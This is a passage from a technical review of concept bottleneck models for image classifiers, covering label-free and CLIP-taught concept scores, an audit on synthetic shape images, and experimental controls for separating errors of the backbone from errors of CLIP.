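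These results support the argument for keeping a specialist classifier. They are weaker evidence about the concepts, because the two groups of models start from different backbones and because a bottleneck of random vectors could do about as well. This model also uses far more concepts per class than other methods. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, VLG-CBM came within a point of this accuracy using an average of five concepts per class, while this model gives almost all 20,000 words a weight for every class.

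Sammani and colleagues repeated the comparison for classifiers of scenes (Places365), satellite images (EuroSAT) and textures (DTD). Their best models reached 53.4%, 94.2% and 68.9%, against 52.7%, 88.6% and 61.9% for the best CLIP-based models. EuroSAT has only ten classes, so the best $\tilde f$ for any of its images is a weighted sum of ten text vectors, which leaves little room for concepts to vary independently of the classes. Sammani and colleagues say that two class names are too few to learn a meaningful mapping.

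### Interventions on birds and everyday objects

This is also why they couldn't run the usual Waterbirds test. Instead, they collected 140 pictures, half of waterbirds on land and half of landbirds on water. They found only 15 suitable landbird photographs in ImageNet and generated the other 55 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The classifiers were ordinary ImageNet models, with the prompts "an image of a waterbird" and "an image of a landbird" as the two classes.

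| Classifier | Unchanged | Bird concepts set to zero | Other concepts scaled to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiT-B/16 | 54.3% | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| DINOv2 | 52.9% | 43.6% | 59.3% |
| BeiT-L/16 | 52.9% | 44.3% | 58.6% |

Accuracy rose, as expected, for all five classifiers that Sammani and colleagues report, but only by six to nine pictures out of 140. Guessing would get 50%. They take the low starting accuracy as a sign that the models rely on the background, but it could equally mean that the models can hardly tell "waterbird" from "landbird". Testing the same species on their usual backgrounds would have distinguished between these explanations, as it did in the Waterbirds test by Balasubramanian and colleagues.

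A second test used ten ImageNet classes with five concepts each, such as "fabric", "fly" and "strings" for a parachute. Setting an image's five concepts to zero lowered accuracy by 19.8 to 20.8 points for all five classifiers, from a ResNet-50 to a much more accurate ConvNeXt. Sammani and colleagues conclude that the concepts matter to the prediction, and in this bottleneck they do. However, the concept-to-class weights come from the text encoder and are the same for all five classifiers, so the size of the drop may mostly reflect those weights. They also did not run a control that removed five unrelated concepts.

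### Are concepts far from the class names placed correctly?

The method no longer depends on CLIP, but the concepts now get their meaning from the text encoder and the class names. Sammani and colleagues say in their abstract that they use up to 400,000 times less text than CLIP-based methods. This figure seems to compare 1,000 class names with CLIP's 400 million captions, and it leaves out the more than a billion pairs of texts used to train the text encoder.

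The most direct evidence on unfamiliar names is in the earlier version. Sammani and colleagues tested whether classifiers they had converted using ImageNet could recognise the 365 scenes in Places365 by name. Accuracy was between 10.6% and 14.4%, compared with 0.24% for a converted classifier with its weights shuffled across classes and 53% to 55% for a linear classifier trained with labels on CLIP's features. The mapping extends beyond the names it was trained on, but not very far. Some of the scenes, such as churches and libraries, are also ImageNet classes, and recognising only 40 such scenes perfectly would be enough for 11% accuracy.

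Sammani and colleagues blame the original classifiers, which they say can't generalise to these scenes, but they didn't test this. A linear classifier trained on the same backbone features with scene labels would show how much scene information the features contain, and any large gap between its accuracy and 14% would be due to the mapping or the text encoder. The published version no longer lists this result among the method's limitations.

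Sammani and colleagues also compared their method's top concepts for each image with those chosen by CLIP. The normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, was between 0.68 and 0.71. They take this as evidence that the method finds the right concepts, although the comparison uses CLIP, the model they wanted to do without, as the standard. They give no baseline for randomly matched images. Two models that recognise the same class would agree on many concepts even if neither responded to anything else in the picture.

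Image captioning is a somewhat better test. Sammani and colleagues had a small language model write captions that matched $\tilde f$ for everyday photographs, many of which show people, who are not an ImageNet class. With a ResNet-50, the captions scored 15.9 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, against 14.6 for the better of two CLIP-based methods, but they scored worse than that method on two other measures. Some captions were strange, such as "Gordon, who was born in a dog and Labrador puppy". In a variant where a language model builds the caption from detected words, replacing the 20,000 common words with concepts written for ImageNet lowered CIDEr from 17.0 to 12.0. This suggests that words outside ImageNet's vocabulary carry useful information about the images.

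The mistakes suggest that some of the meaning comes from the text encoder rather than the classifier. For the bird "drake", the top concepts included "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. For the African grey parrot, they included "ethiopian", "tanzania" and "purple". An image classifier doesn't need to represent Rihanna to recognise a duck. Sammani and colleagues reply that "duck" was also among the top concepts, that concept lists written for ImageNet reduce the problem, and that CLIP-based models have it too. They also say that the wrong associations contribute only about 0.01% of the class score. But with 20,000 concepts the average contribution is 0.005%, so almost any short list of top concepts accounts for very little of the prediction.

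Some of Sammani and colleagues' successes may have the same source. They explain how a classifier tells hammerhead sharks from tiger sharks using the concepts "harpoon" and "lobster hammer", which they link to the shape of the head. The word "hammer" in the class name could explain "lobster hammer" without any image. The top concept for a dumbbell was "lift arm on the side", which they attribute to the many training photographs that show an arm lifting the dumbbell. But a text encoder would probably place "lift arm" close to "dumbbell" even without those photographs. One could check by training a second classifier on photographs of dumbbells without arms and converting it in the same way. If "lift arm" still ranked first, the association would come from the text encoder.

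## An audit on images whose true concepts are known

Few of the evaluations so far compare concept scores with what is in the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues made this comparison using artificial images whose concepts they knew exactly. Their audit covers *post-hoc* concept bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to a pretrained backbone. These include label-free models and VLG-CBM, which gets its yes/no labels from the object detector Grounding DINO.

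### Random concepts can be as accurate as named ones

Schmalwasser and colleagues first explain why the finished classifier's accuracy is poor evidence about its concepts. A feature vector may have 2,048 entries, but many of them depend on one another, so the vectors that real images produce fill only a small part of the space. Suppose they fill a flat slice with m dimensions. Each feature vector is then f(x) = Uz, where the columns of the matrix U span the slice and z is a list of m numbers. A concept layer made of K random weight vectors, the rows of a matrix R, produces the scores c = RUz. If K is at least m, one can almost certainly recover the features exactly:

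$$\hat f = U(RU)^{+}c,$$

where the plus sign again marks a pseudoinverse.

For example, suppose a backbone has three features and the third always equals the sum of the first two, so every feature vector has the form (u, v, u + v). The random weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0.6, 0.1) give the scores $s_1 = 0.8u + 0.1v$ and $s_2 = -0.3u + 0.7v$. Then $u = (0.7s_1 - 0.1s_2)/0.59$ and $v = (0.3s_1 + 0.8s_2)/0.59$, so the two meaningless scores contain all the information in the features, and a linear final layer can recover the features from them.

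Srivastava and colleagues' bound guarantees a perfect copy of the classifier only when there are as many random projections as features. This argument lowers the requirement to m. Real feature vectors don't lie exactly in a flat slice, but Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a similar result for curved surfaces. In that result, the number of projections needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension and only with the logarithm of the number of features, although the final classifier may have to be non-linear.

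They tested the argument on CIFAR-100 with a CLIP ResNet-50 as the backbone. They used random weight vectors as concepts, froze them, and trained only the final linear layer. As they added more vectors, accuracy approached that of the backbone without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the features from the scores with less and less error. Models with named concepts, taken from Broden, the knowledge graph ConceptNet or GPT-3.5, were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random vectors. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, CUB and the artificial images.

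*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a "linearity problem" that makes recent models bypass the concept bottleneck entirely. The two findings probably have the same cause, since two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one. Accuracy is more informative when each class can use only a few concepts, as in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, where random projections were far less accurate than VLG-CBM.

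Random concepts are also useful for checking measures of faithfulness to the backbone. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that such measures should rate explanations built from random concepts as less faithful, and report that earlier measures fail this test.

### When a teacher's mistakes do no harm

If accuracy can't tell good concept scores from bad ones, one has to look at how the projection learned them. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive when a projection trained on a teacher's labels is as good as one trained on the true labels. Let $\tilde c_k(x)$ be the teacher's label for concept k on image x, $c^*_k(x)$ the true value and $\hat c_k(x)$ the projection's output. The derivation covers squared error, cross-entropy and related losses, for which the slope of the loss with respect to the weight from feature j to concept k is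 proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_k - \text{label}_k)\, f_j\big].$$

Training on the teacher's labels stops where this slope is zero for every feature, so $\mathbb{E}[(\hat c_k - \tilde c_k) f_j] = 0$. At the same weights, the slope of the loss against the *true* labels is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_k - c^*_k) f_j\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_k - \tilde c_k) f_j\big]}_{0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_k - c^*_k) f_j\big] = \mathbb{E}[\delta_k f_j],$$

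where $\delta_k = \tilde c_k - c^*_k$ is the teacher's error. These losses have no local minima apart from the global one, so a slope of zero means that the weights are the best possible. The projection is therefore faithful to the concept exactly when $\mathbb{E}[\delta_k f_j] = 0$ for every feature j. This happens if the teacher makes no errors, or if its errors average out to zero against each of the backbone's features.

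With squared error, one can also work out what goes wrong when the condition fails. The weights learned from the teacher are

$$\tilde w = w^* + \mathbb{E}[ff^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[f\delta],$$

where $w^*$ are the weights that the true labels would give. The second term is what one gets by fitting the teacher's error to the features. The projection therefore learns the concept plus whatever part of the teacher's error the backbone can predict.

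Suppose the "boat" teacher that responds to water scores 100 images, of which 30 show a boat on water, 20 show an empty lake and 50 show neither a boat nor water. The backbone has one feature that is 1 when there is water and another that is 1 when there is a hull. The teacher is wrong only on the 20 lakes, so its error equals the water feature minus the hull feature. Fitting to the true labels would give weights of 0 for water and 1 for hull. Fitting to the teacher adds the error's weights, 1 for water and −1 for hull, so the learned "boat" output has weights of 1 for water and 0 for hull and detects only water.

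Another teacher might start from the true label and add or subtract about 0.45 at random. Its average squared error is also 0.2, but its errors are unrelated to both features, so with enough images the projection ends up with the correct weights.

The harm also depends on the backbone. If the backbone had a hull feature and an offset but no water feature, the projection could not copy the teacher's mistake exactly. It would give images with a hull a score of 1 and all others 0.29, because 20 of the 70 images without a hull show water. These scores violate the condition but still separate boats from everything else.

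A score is faithful in this sense if it is as good as the backbone allows, which may still be poor. If a backbone's features contained no information about boats, even a constant boat score would count as faithful.

The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum of a loss derived from a probability model, without a penalty on the weights or early stopping. Cosine-cubed similarity, which label-free models use, is not such a loss. If a score c has symmetric random errors with variance σ², its cube averages c³ + 3σ²c instead of c³, so the errors don't cancel exactly. They weaken the extra emphasis on extreme images but keep the order of the scores. VLG-CBM's cross-entropy is closer to the assumptions, although its rescaling weights some labels more than others. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to either method, and the condition is only a guide.

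### Shapes with known colours and textures

Testing the condition requires true labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a collection of computer-generated images that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Explaining Explainability*. Each image shows geometric objects with a colour, a shape and a texture, such as a red striped square. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). That makes ten concepts and 36 combinations, which matches the chance level of 1/36 that Schmalwasser and colleagues give for their task.

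They trained a small convolutional network on images with several objects, froze it, and used it as the backbone for the simpler task of naming the combination in a single-object image. A projection trained with the true concept labels on single-object images got every concept right. The backbone's features therefore contain all ten concepts, so if a projection gets them wrong, the cause must be bad labels, unsuitable training images or an unsuitable loss.

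Besides concept accuracy, they measured how well two final classifiers worked on the projection's outputs. One was an ordinary trained layer, which can compensate for wrong concept scores. If the "red" output is high for blue objects, the layer can learn to treat it as evidence for blue. The other, the *oracle classifier*, applies the rule that would be right if the scores were correct, so it labels an object that scores as red, striped and square a red striped square. A large gap in accuracy between the two means the trained layer is compensating for bad concept scores.

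### Results for four sources of labels

The first three rows use the label-free method and the last uses VLG-CBM. Using DINOv3 as a teacher requires a text encoder trained to match its image features. The second column seems to measure agreement with the training labels, since a perfect projection would agree with 75% of labels when a quarter are wrong.

| Training labels | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on true concepts | Oracle classifier | Trained classifier |
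|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy would not have revealed errors in the concepts. Agreement with the teacher is not a reliable guide either. The projection trained on noisy labels matched its labels less well than the CLIP and DINOv3 projections matched theirs, but it was by far the most accurate on the true concepts. The 0.45 cutoff in label-free models has the same limitation.

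Each image has three of the ten concepts, so a projection that marked every concept as absent would have an accuracy of 0.70 on true concepts. The CLIP and DINOv3 projections do worse, at 0.56 and 0.58. But this accuracy depends on the threshold for counting a concept as present, and the oracle results suggest that the scores contain more information than these figures imply. Guessing would give the oracle an accuracy of 0.03. If the oracle picks the highest-scoring colour, shape and texture, and mistakes in the three are independent, its accuracy of 0.54 for CLIP means that each choice is right about 81% of the time. For DINOv3 it would be about 92%.

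Grounding DINO shows the opposite pattern. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it labelled triangles and blue objects perfectly but struggled to detect the other concepts. A projection that predicts "absent" too often still gets most of the absent concepts right, so the score of 0.85 can hide serious failures. This does not fully explain the oracle's 0.04, because an ideal decision rule applied to the projection's predictions should do better even if the projection missed half of the concepts that are present. The oracle may also be sensitive to the size of the raw scores. For example, the score for one colour might be so large that it is the highest on nearly every image.

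The noisy labels are a useful control, but they don't strictly meet the condition either. Flipping a label can only lower it when the concept is present and only raise it when the concept is absent. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the average error is −0.25 for images with the concept and +0.25 for images without it, so the error is correlated with any feature that indicates the concept. This does little harm, because the best prediction ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1, and a cutoff at 0.5 still gives the right answer. The condition is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants correct yes/no answers.

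### Training on the wrong images

Errors can come from the training images as well as from the teacher. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained projections, in this test concept activation vectors, with correct labels but on different sets of images. The last column shows the average cosine between each learned weight vector and a reference vector trained with true labels on the single-object images.

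| Images used for training | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy on single-object images | Oracle classifier | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

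The trained classifier again scored 1.00 in every row. A shifted cutoff would explain the apparent contradiction in the second row. Several red objects probably produce a stronger signal than one, so a cutoff learned from crowded images is too high for a single object. The projection then always predicts "no", which gives exactly 0.70. The scores are still in the right order, so the oracle makes almost no mistakes.

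Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a way to detect unsuitable training images without any concept labels. They train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from the backbone's features, and compute

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon),$$

where ε is its error rate. If it can only guess, ε is 0.5 and the estimate is 0. If it never errs, the estimate is 2. This number is part of an upper bound on the projection's error on the new images. On Elements, its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9. In a test with CUB and Broden images the correlation was above 0.85, but with only two collections there are four pairings, two of which match a collection with itself.

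The same check could be useful for text-to-concept. Moayeri and colleagues fitted their aligner on ImageNet photographs, so a high $\hat d$ between those photographs and, for example, medical scans would be a reason to distrust its scores on the scans.

### Two measures that don't separate good from bad

Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared the weight vectors of the projections in the first table with the reference vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.02 for the noisy labels, 0.05 for CLIP, 0.05 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for Grounding DINO. Similarity was near zero even where accuracy was 0.98, so cosine similarity can't distinguish faithful projections from unfaithful ones here.

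The likely reason is that very different weights can produce the same scores. In the backbone with feature vectors (u, v, u + v), the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1) both give u, but the cosine between them is 0. Label-free training starts from random weights and probably changes them little in directions where the features don't vary. The measure works better in the second table, where both sets of weights come from the same procedure. Comparing the scores that two projections give to the same images would avoid the problem.

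The other measure is based on the condition on the teacher's errors. For each concept and feature, Schmalwasser and colleagues computed the absolute correlation between the teacher's error and the feature. With randomly flipped labels, the correlations were close to zero, presumably because any single feature is only weakly related to a concept. With all three teachers, many correlations were statistically significant, so the teachers' errors are systematic.

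They suggest using the average correlation to rank teachers. It was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the best. But ranking them by the oracle classifier gives exactly the reverse order, with DINOv3 far ahead. Ranking them by concept accuracy gives a third order, with Grounding DINO first and CLIP last.

The differences between the averages are small, and the average leaves out the size of the errors, which Schmalwasser and colleagues say also matters. A more basic problem is that it measures the correlation with one feature at a time. If an error were the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance, its correlation with each would be only 0.1, but the features together would predict it perfectly and the projection could copy all of it. The formula for $\tilde w$ suggests measuring how much of the teacher's error all the features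 predict jointly. That measure would also need careful interpretation, since a predictable error may only shrink the scores, as it does with flipped labels.

### The same test on bird photographs

Elements shows geometric shapes on a white background, which are very unlike the photographs that CLIP and Grounding DINO learned from. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures on Elements to this difference. In their appendix, they repeat the error analysis on the first 50 concepts of CUB, using the human annotations as the truth. The errors of all three teachers again correlated significantly with the backbone's features. For labels with 40% random flips, the number of significant correlations was no higher than expected by chance.

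This shows that systematic errors also occur on natural photographs, but not how much damage they do. The ResNet-18 backbone has a 512-entry feature vector, which gives 25,600 pairs of concept and feature. With the roughly 6,000 training images in CUB, a correlation of about 0.06 would be significant even after correcting for that many comparisons. The accuracy figures for teacher-labelled projections come only from Elements, so there is no bird equivalent of the drop from 0.98 to 0.56.

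Because CUB's annotations are noisy, some of the errors the analysis attributes to a teacher may be the annotators', and those can be systematic too. For example, if annotators tend to miss markings on small dark birds, a teacher that detects those markings will appear to make errors that correlate with features for small dark birds.

In Srivastava and colleagues' check on the bird photographs in CUB, Grounding DINO missed very few concepts, and its main error was reporting absent ones. On the shapes in Elements, its errors were mostly missed concepts. The oracle accuracy of 0.04 is therefore a poor estimate of how well VLG-CBM would do on photographs.

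### How far the results carry over

Other work suggests that CLIP's difficulties extend beyond artificial images. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests whether CLIP can distinguish a concept that is present in an image from one that is only associated with the image's class. It reports failure rates of 40 to 50%, with CLIP often giving higher scores to images without the concept than to images with it. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) starts from the observation that vision–language models entangle related concepts, so that groups of scores rise together. The "boat" teacher makes this kind of error, and a backbone that represents water could learn it.

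*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes a study that trained a bottleneck classifier on CLIP's concept scores and found that it relied on irrelevant concepts. The classifier's agreement with the true concepts was close to 0%, compared with about 97% for an oracle model. The classifier also did better with CLIP's scores, on which it had been trained, than with the true concepts.

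Photographs also contain concepts that tend to occur together, such as boats and water. Elements largely avoids this difficulty, because in the audit's task every colour can occur with every shape and texture. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on versions of Elements that restricted these combinations. When only triangles could be red, the directions for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, although both came from correct labels. A standard test then suggested that redness helped the network recognise striped triangles. It probably didn't, since the network correctly classified all 2,374 images with striped triangles, whatever their colour. In photographs, even perfect labels may therefore not produce a "boat" direction that is separate from "water".

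The audit compares concept scores only with the image, so it measures faithfulness to the concept and not to the backbone. These two kinds of faithfulness are closer than usual on Elements, because Nicolson and colleagues designed the classes so that a network can't classify the objects accurately without representing colour, shape and texture separately. A "red" score that fails to track redness therefore also misrepresents a backbone that does represent it. An ordinary ImageNet classifier may not represent these concepts separately, so a wrong score could still accurately reflect what the backbone has learned.

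The teams whose methods the audit tests appear not to have published a reply. Oikarinen and colleagues could fairly answer that they expected their method to work best where CLIP does, and that coloured shapes on white are not such a case. That would explain the low scores on Elements, but not why the finished classifier reached 99% with no sign of a problem. A user with photographs from an unfamiliar field would have no warning either. The most useful next experiment would probably be to repeat the oracle test on photographs with reliable concept labels, such as those in RIVAL10.

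## Separating the backbone's share from CLIP's

When a concept score is wrong, the fault may lie with the backbone or with CLIP, and the remedy depends on which. The way the mapping works gives part of the answer. With squared error and an offset, the weights that a concept projection learns for concept k are

$$w_k = \Sigma_f^{-1}\,\text{Cov}(f, P_{:,k}),$$

where $\Sigma_f$ is the covariance matrix of the backbone's features over the training images. CLIP affects only the second factor, which has one number per feature, or 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and scoring a new image doesn't involve CLIP at all.

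A score can therefore reflect only what the backbone encodes about the image. If digitally removing the stripes from a photograph of a zebra leaves the feature vector unchanged, the "striped" score won't change either, no matter how much CLIP's own score drops.

CLIP's scores determine which weighted sum of the backbone's features is assigned to each concept name. The training images also affect this, because they determine which features vary together. If a backbone recognises zebras only by their outline, the mapping can still produce a high "striped" output for them, because CLIP gave the zebras in the training images high "striped" scores.

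### Two ways to get a wrong "boat" score

Let b be how strongly an image shows a boat and w how much water it shows. Both are standardised, and their correlation over the training images is 0.7.

*A teacher that mixes boats and water.* The backbone has one feature for boats (b) and another for water (w). CLIP's "boat" score rises equally with both. The sum b + w has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.4, so the standardised CLIP score is (b + w)/1.84. The projection can copy this score exactly, so its cosine-cubed similarity is 1, the maximum.

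If the backbone encodes only water, its only feature is w, and the "boat" output must be a multiple of w. When CLIP's "boat" score is correct and equals b, the output's correlation with that score is 0.7. If b and w are jointly normal, the cosine-cubed similarity is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7³, or about 0.56. This is above the 0.45 cutoff, so a label-free model would keep this water detector under the name "boat".

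| Image | b | w | Output with the mixing teacher | Output with the water-only backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Boat in dry dock | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Empty lake | −0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |

Both outputs rank the empty lake above the boat in dry dock. Better labels would fix this in the mixing-teacher case, because the mapping could have used weights of 1 for b and 0 for w. No labels can fix it when the backbone encodes only water.

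The similarity isn't enough to identify the cause, and it is higher when the error comes from the teacher. A check on typical images could also easily miss the mixing teacher's error, because that teacher's output has a correlation of 0.92 with b. The water-only output is worse, with only about 39% of the images in its top 5% also among the 5% with the highest b.

### Why the quality of the fit is ambiguous

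A good fit can mean that the backbone encodes the concept, something that usually occurs with it, or the same mixture as CLIP's score. It can also mean that the backbone recognises the class and the mapping outputs roughly that class's average score.

A poor fit is also hard to interpret. Suppose the backbone encodes boats perfectly, but three quarters of the variation in CLIP's "boat" score is noise, so that its correlation with b is only 0.5. With enough training images, the projection learns to output b, because the noise is unrelated to the features. The similarity is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.35, so the cutoff removes a perfect boat detector, although it kept the water detector, which scored 0.56.

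In the audit by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the projection trained on randomly flipped labels likewise matched its labels poorly but predicted nearly all the true concepts correctly. The fit can also be poor when the concept hardly varies across the images, as with beds in CIFAR-10, or when the features encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

A cutoff on the fit therefore filters out concepts on which CLIP and the backbone disagree, whichever of them is right.

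### CLIP as its own teacher

In the limiting case, the backbone and the teacher are the same model. *AnyBottle* re-ran the label-free method as a baseline with CLIP ViT-B/16 in both roles. It kept the original prompts, filters and cosine-cubed loss, but replaced the retired GPT-3 model with GPT-4o-mini.

A concept's text vector already reproduces its column of P almost exactly, so training does little more than relearn CLIP's text vectors, which were available from the start.

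The 0.45 cutoff also stops working, because any phrase would reach a similarity close to 1, even one that no photograph can show, such as "Tuesday afternoon". But Oikarinen and colleagues' original run on CIFAR-10 lost five concepts at the cutoff, which suggests that its backbone and teacher were different CLIP models.

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) drop the projection. They use CLIP's image encoder as the backbone and CLIP's similarities as the concept scores, and train only a sparse final layer. This is more efficient and makes it clear that CLIP is the only model involved.

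They tested whether a bottleneck reduces gender bias, using 20,792 photographs of people in 200 kinds of activity. They measured bias amplification, which is how much more accurately one can guess a person's gender from the classifier's predictions than from the true activity labels, after randomly corrupting those labels to match the classifier's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
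|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 30.7% | 7.1% |
| Dense layer on CLIP's features | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Bottleneck of CLIP's concept scores | 41.5% | 8.2% |

The bottleneck is only slightly less biased than the dense layer, although most of its concepts have nothing to do with gender. Tong and colleagues suspect leakage, which is plausible because they started from almost 2,000 concepts, and that many weighted sums of the embedding's 512 numbers can preserve nearly all of its information. For a photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. Keeping only the 25 largest contributions changed the prediction from "frying" to "cooking".

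These findings about CLIP are useful, but they provide no evidence about the bias of a separately trained activity classifier. Similarly, using a CLIP backbone for the label-free method is fair when comparing the accuracy of bottlenecks, but it doesn't test whether the method can explain another vision model.

### What each control changes

When the backbone and the teacher do differ, one can estimate their shares by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed.

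| What changes | What stays fixed | What a change in the scores points to |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Backbone and images | CLIP's share |
| Backbone | Teacher and images | The backbone's share |
| Backbone's weights, reset to random values | Architecture and teacher | What the backbone learned in training |
| Test images | The trained mapping | Associations specific to the training images |
| Labels, from people instead of CLIP | Backbone and images | CLIP's mistakes |
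| Features, edited along the concept's direction | The original classifier | Whether the classifier uses the direction |
| Concept, replaced by a meaningless one | Everything else | How well any target would fit |

### Changing the teacher

In the cleanest published comparison, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained label-free projections on the same small convolutional backbone with two teachers, CLIP and DINOv3, both ViT-B/16. The oracle classifier, which applies the correct rule to the concept scores, reached 54% with CLIP and 78% with DINOv3. The backbone and loss were the same, so the teacher accounts for the 24-point difference.

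They also tested Grounding DINO, but together with VLG-CBM's loss, so that result reflects both changes. All three comparisons use geometric shapes. Nobody seems to have trained projections on an ordinary ImageNet classifier with several teachers and reported how often the resulting scores agree on photographs.

Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because teachers can make the same mistakes. For example, models trained on web captions probably all learned to associate boats with water.

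*AnyBottle* changes the teacher more radically in its own method, using a small classifier trained on the same frozen backbone. It selects sparse-autoencoder units that help a simple linear model match this classifier. Because an automated agent names the units only afterwards, testing its guesses on generated and edited images, the directions in feature space don't depend on a list of names. *AnyBottle* warns that it selects units for reducing disagreement with the teacher, not for being correct, so the bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut the teacher takes.

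The names can still be wrong. The agent named one unit after a petrol pump's nozzle and a car's fuel inlet, but the unit also responds to handle-like parts that more plausibly belong to chainsaws. The backbone in these image experiments is built on CLIP, so the experiments don't show how the approach would work on an unrelated vision model.

### Changing the backbone

Moayeri and colleagues aligned many backbones to the same CLIP model, so the differences they found between backbones on colour patches and digits can't come from CLIP. They could, however, come from how well each aligner fitted.

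That qualification also applies to the comparison by Canizales and colleagues, where VGG19 had the fewest plausible explanations, possibly because of poor linear maps. The vocabulary size also differed, with 150 concepts for CLIP, 300 for ResNet-18 and 200 for VGG19. They also dropped one of their three erasure methods for VGG19, because rewriting its embeddings as sums of concept vectors often changed the prediction even when nothing was erased. The comparison therefore can't show that VGG19 relies on stranger concepts than ResNet-18.

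Other comparisons change both the backbone and the concepts. In *AnyBottle*, the label-free baseline uses a CLIP transformer and GPT-generated phrases, while another uses an ImageNet ResNet-50 and unlabelled visual patterns. *AnyBottle* therefore says that absolute accuracies are not comparable, and measures each method against a classifier trained on that method's features.

A better design would use one teacher, one concept list and one set of images for all backbones, and report the fit for each concept. If "striped" fits well for one backbone and badly for another, noise in CLIP's scores can't explain the difference, since the noise is the same for both.

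### Human labels

Human labels distinguish the mixing teacher from the water-only backbone if they are used both to train a second projection and to grade the results. The table shows the correlation with b, the true strength of the boat, in each example.

| | CLIP's own score | Projection trained on CLIP | Projection trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher mixes boats and water | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
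| Backbone encodes only water | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last column is the best score a linear projection of the backbone can reach. If it is well above the middle column, the teacher is limiting the score. If the two are equal and low, the backbone is limiting it.

On the artificial shapes in the audit, accuracy on true concepts was 1.00 with true labels and 0.56 with CLIP's labels, so the loss comes from CLIP's labels. For photographs, published figures fill only part of the table. Moayeri and colleagues graded aligned scores against human attribute labels and got an average AUROC of 0.8, but didn't train a projection on those labels. Koh and colleagues trained readouts on human labels for birds before CLIP existed. Nobody appears to have reported all three columns for the same photographs and backbone.

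Correct concept scores also don't guarantee that the final layer uses them as intended, because a bottleneck can still pass along other information. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this leakage for projections trained with correct labels on different sets of images. Their leakage score is 0 by definition for the correct rule. The projection trained on the right images made no concept errors, yet its final layer had the highest score, 0.56. Projections with concept errors of 32% to 50% scored between 0.41 and 0.49.

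### Images from outside the training set

A mapping that has learned associations instead of concepts should fail on images where the associations break, such as boats in dry dock. The audit's bound describes how large the failure can be:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

$J_{\text{aux}}$ is the average absolute error on the training images, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the new ones. Ω accounts for the limited number of images, λ is the error of the best single projection for both sets, and $\hat d$ is the audit's measure of how different the two sets are. For a concept score between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1. When a classifier can tell the sets apart perfectly, $\hat d$ reaches 2 and the bound doesn't rule out any possible error, so it is more useful as a warning than as a prediction.

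Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried this on photographs, pairing similar concepts from two collections, such as "bill" in CUB and "beak" in Broden. To imitate a user without labels for the new images, they took positive examples from one collection and negative examples from the other. A "beak" projection can then succeed by detecting which collection a photograph comes from, in which case it will fail on a collection of birds. The errors they measured are realistic for people who build training sets this way, but part of the error comes from the sampling rather than from differences in how beaks look.

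None of these tests removes a concept from a CLIP aligner's training images and then checks the aligner's scores for that concept on images that contain it. The closest is Moayeri and colleagues' SimCLR test with a third of ImageNet's classes, but it measured class accuracy.

### Editing the backbone's features

Testing whether the classifier uses a concept requires changing the features and running the original last layer on them, so human labels can't settle it. Interventions in a label-free model leave the features unchanged. They change the concept score after the projection, which affects only the newly trained final layer.

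One can make the edit directly in the backbone's space. Subtracting from f(x) just enough of the direction $w_k$ to bring the concept score s back to its average $\bar s$ changes the original score for class c by

$$-\,(s-\bar s)\,\frac{w_k \cdot v_c}{\lVert w_k\rVert^2},$$

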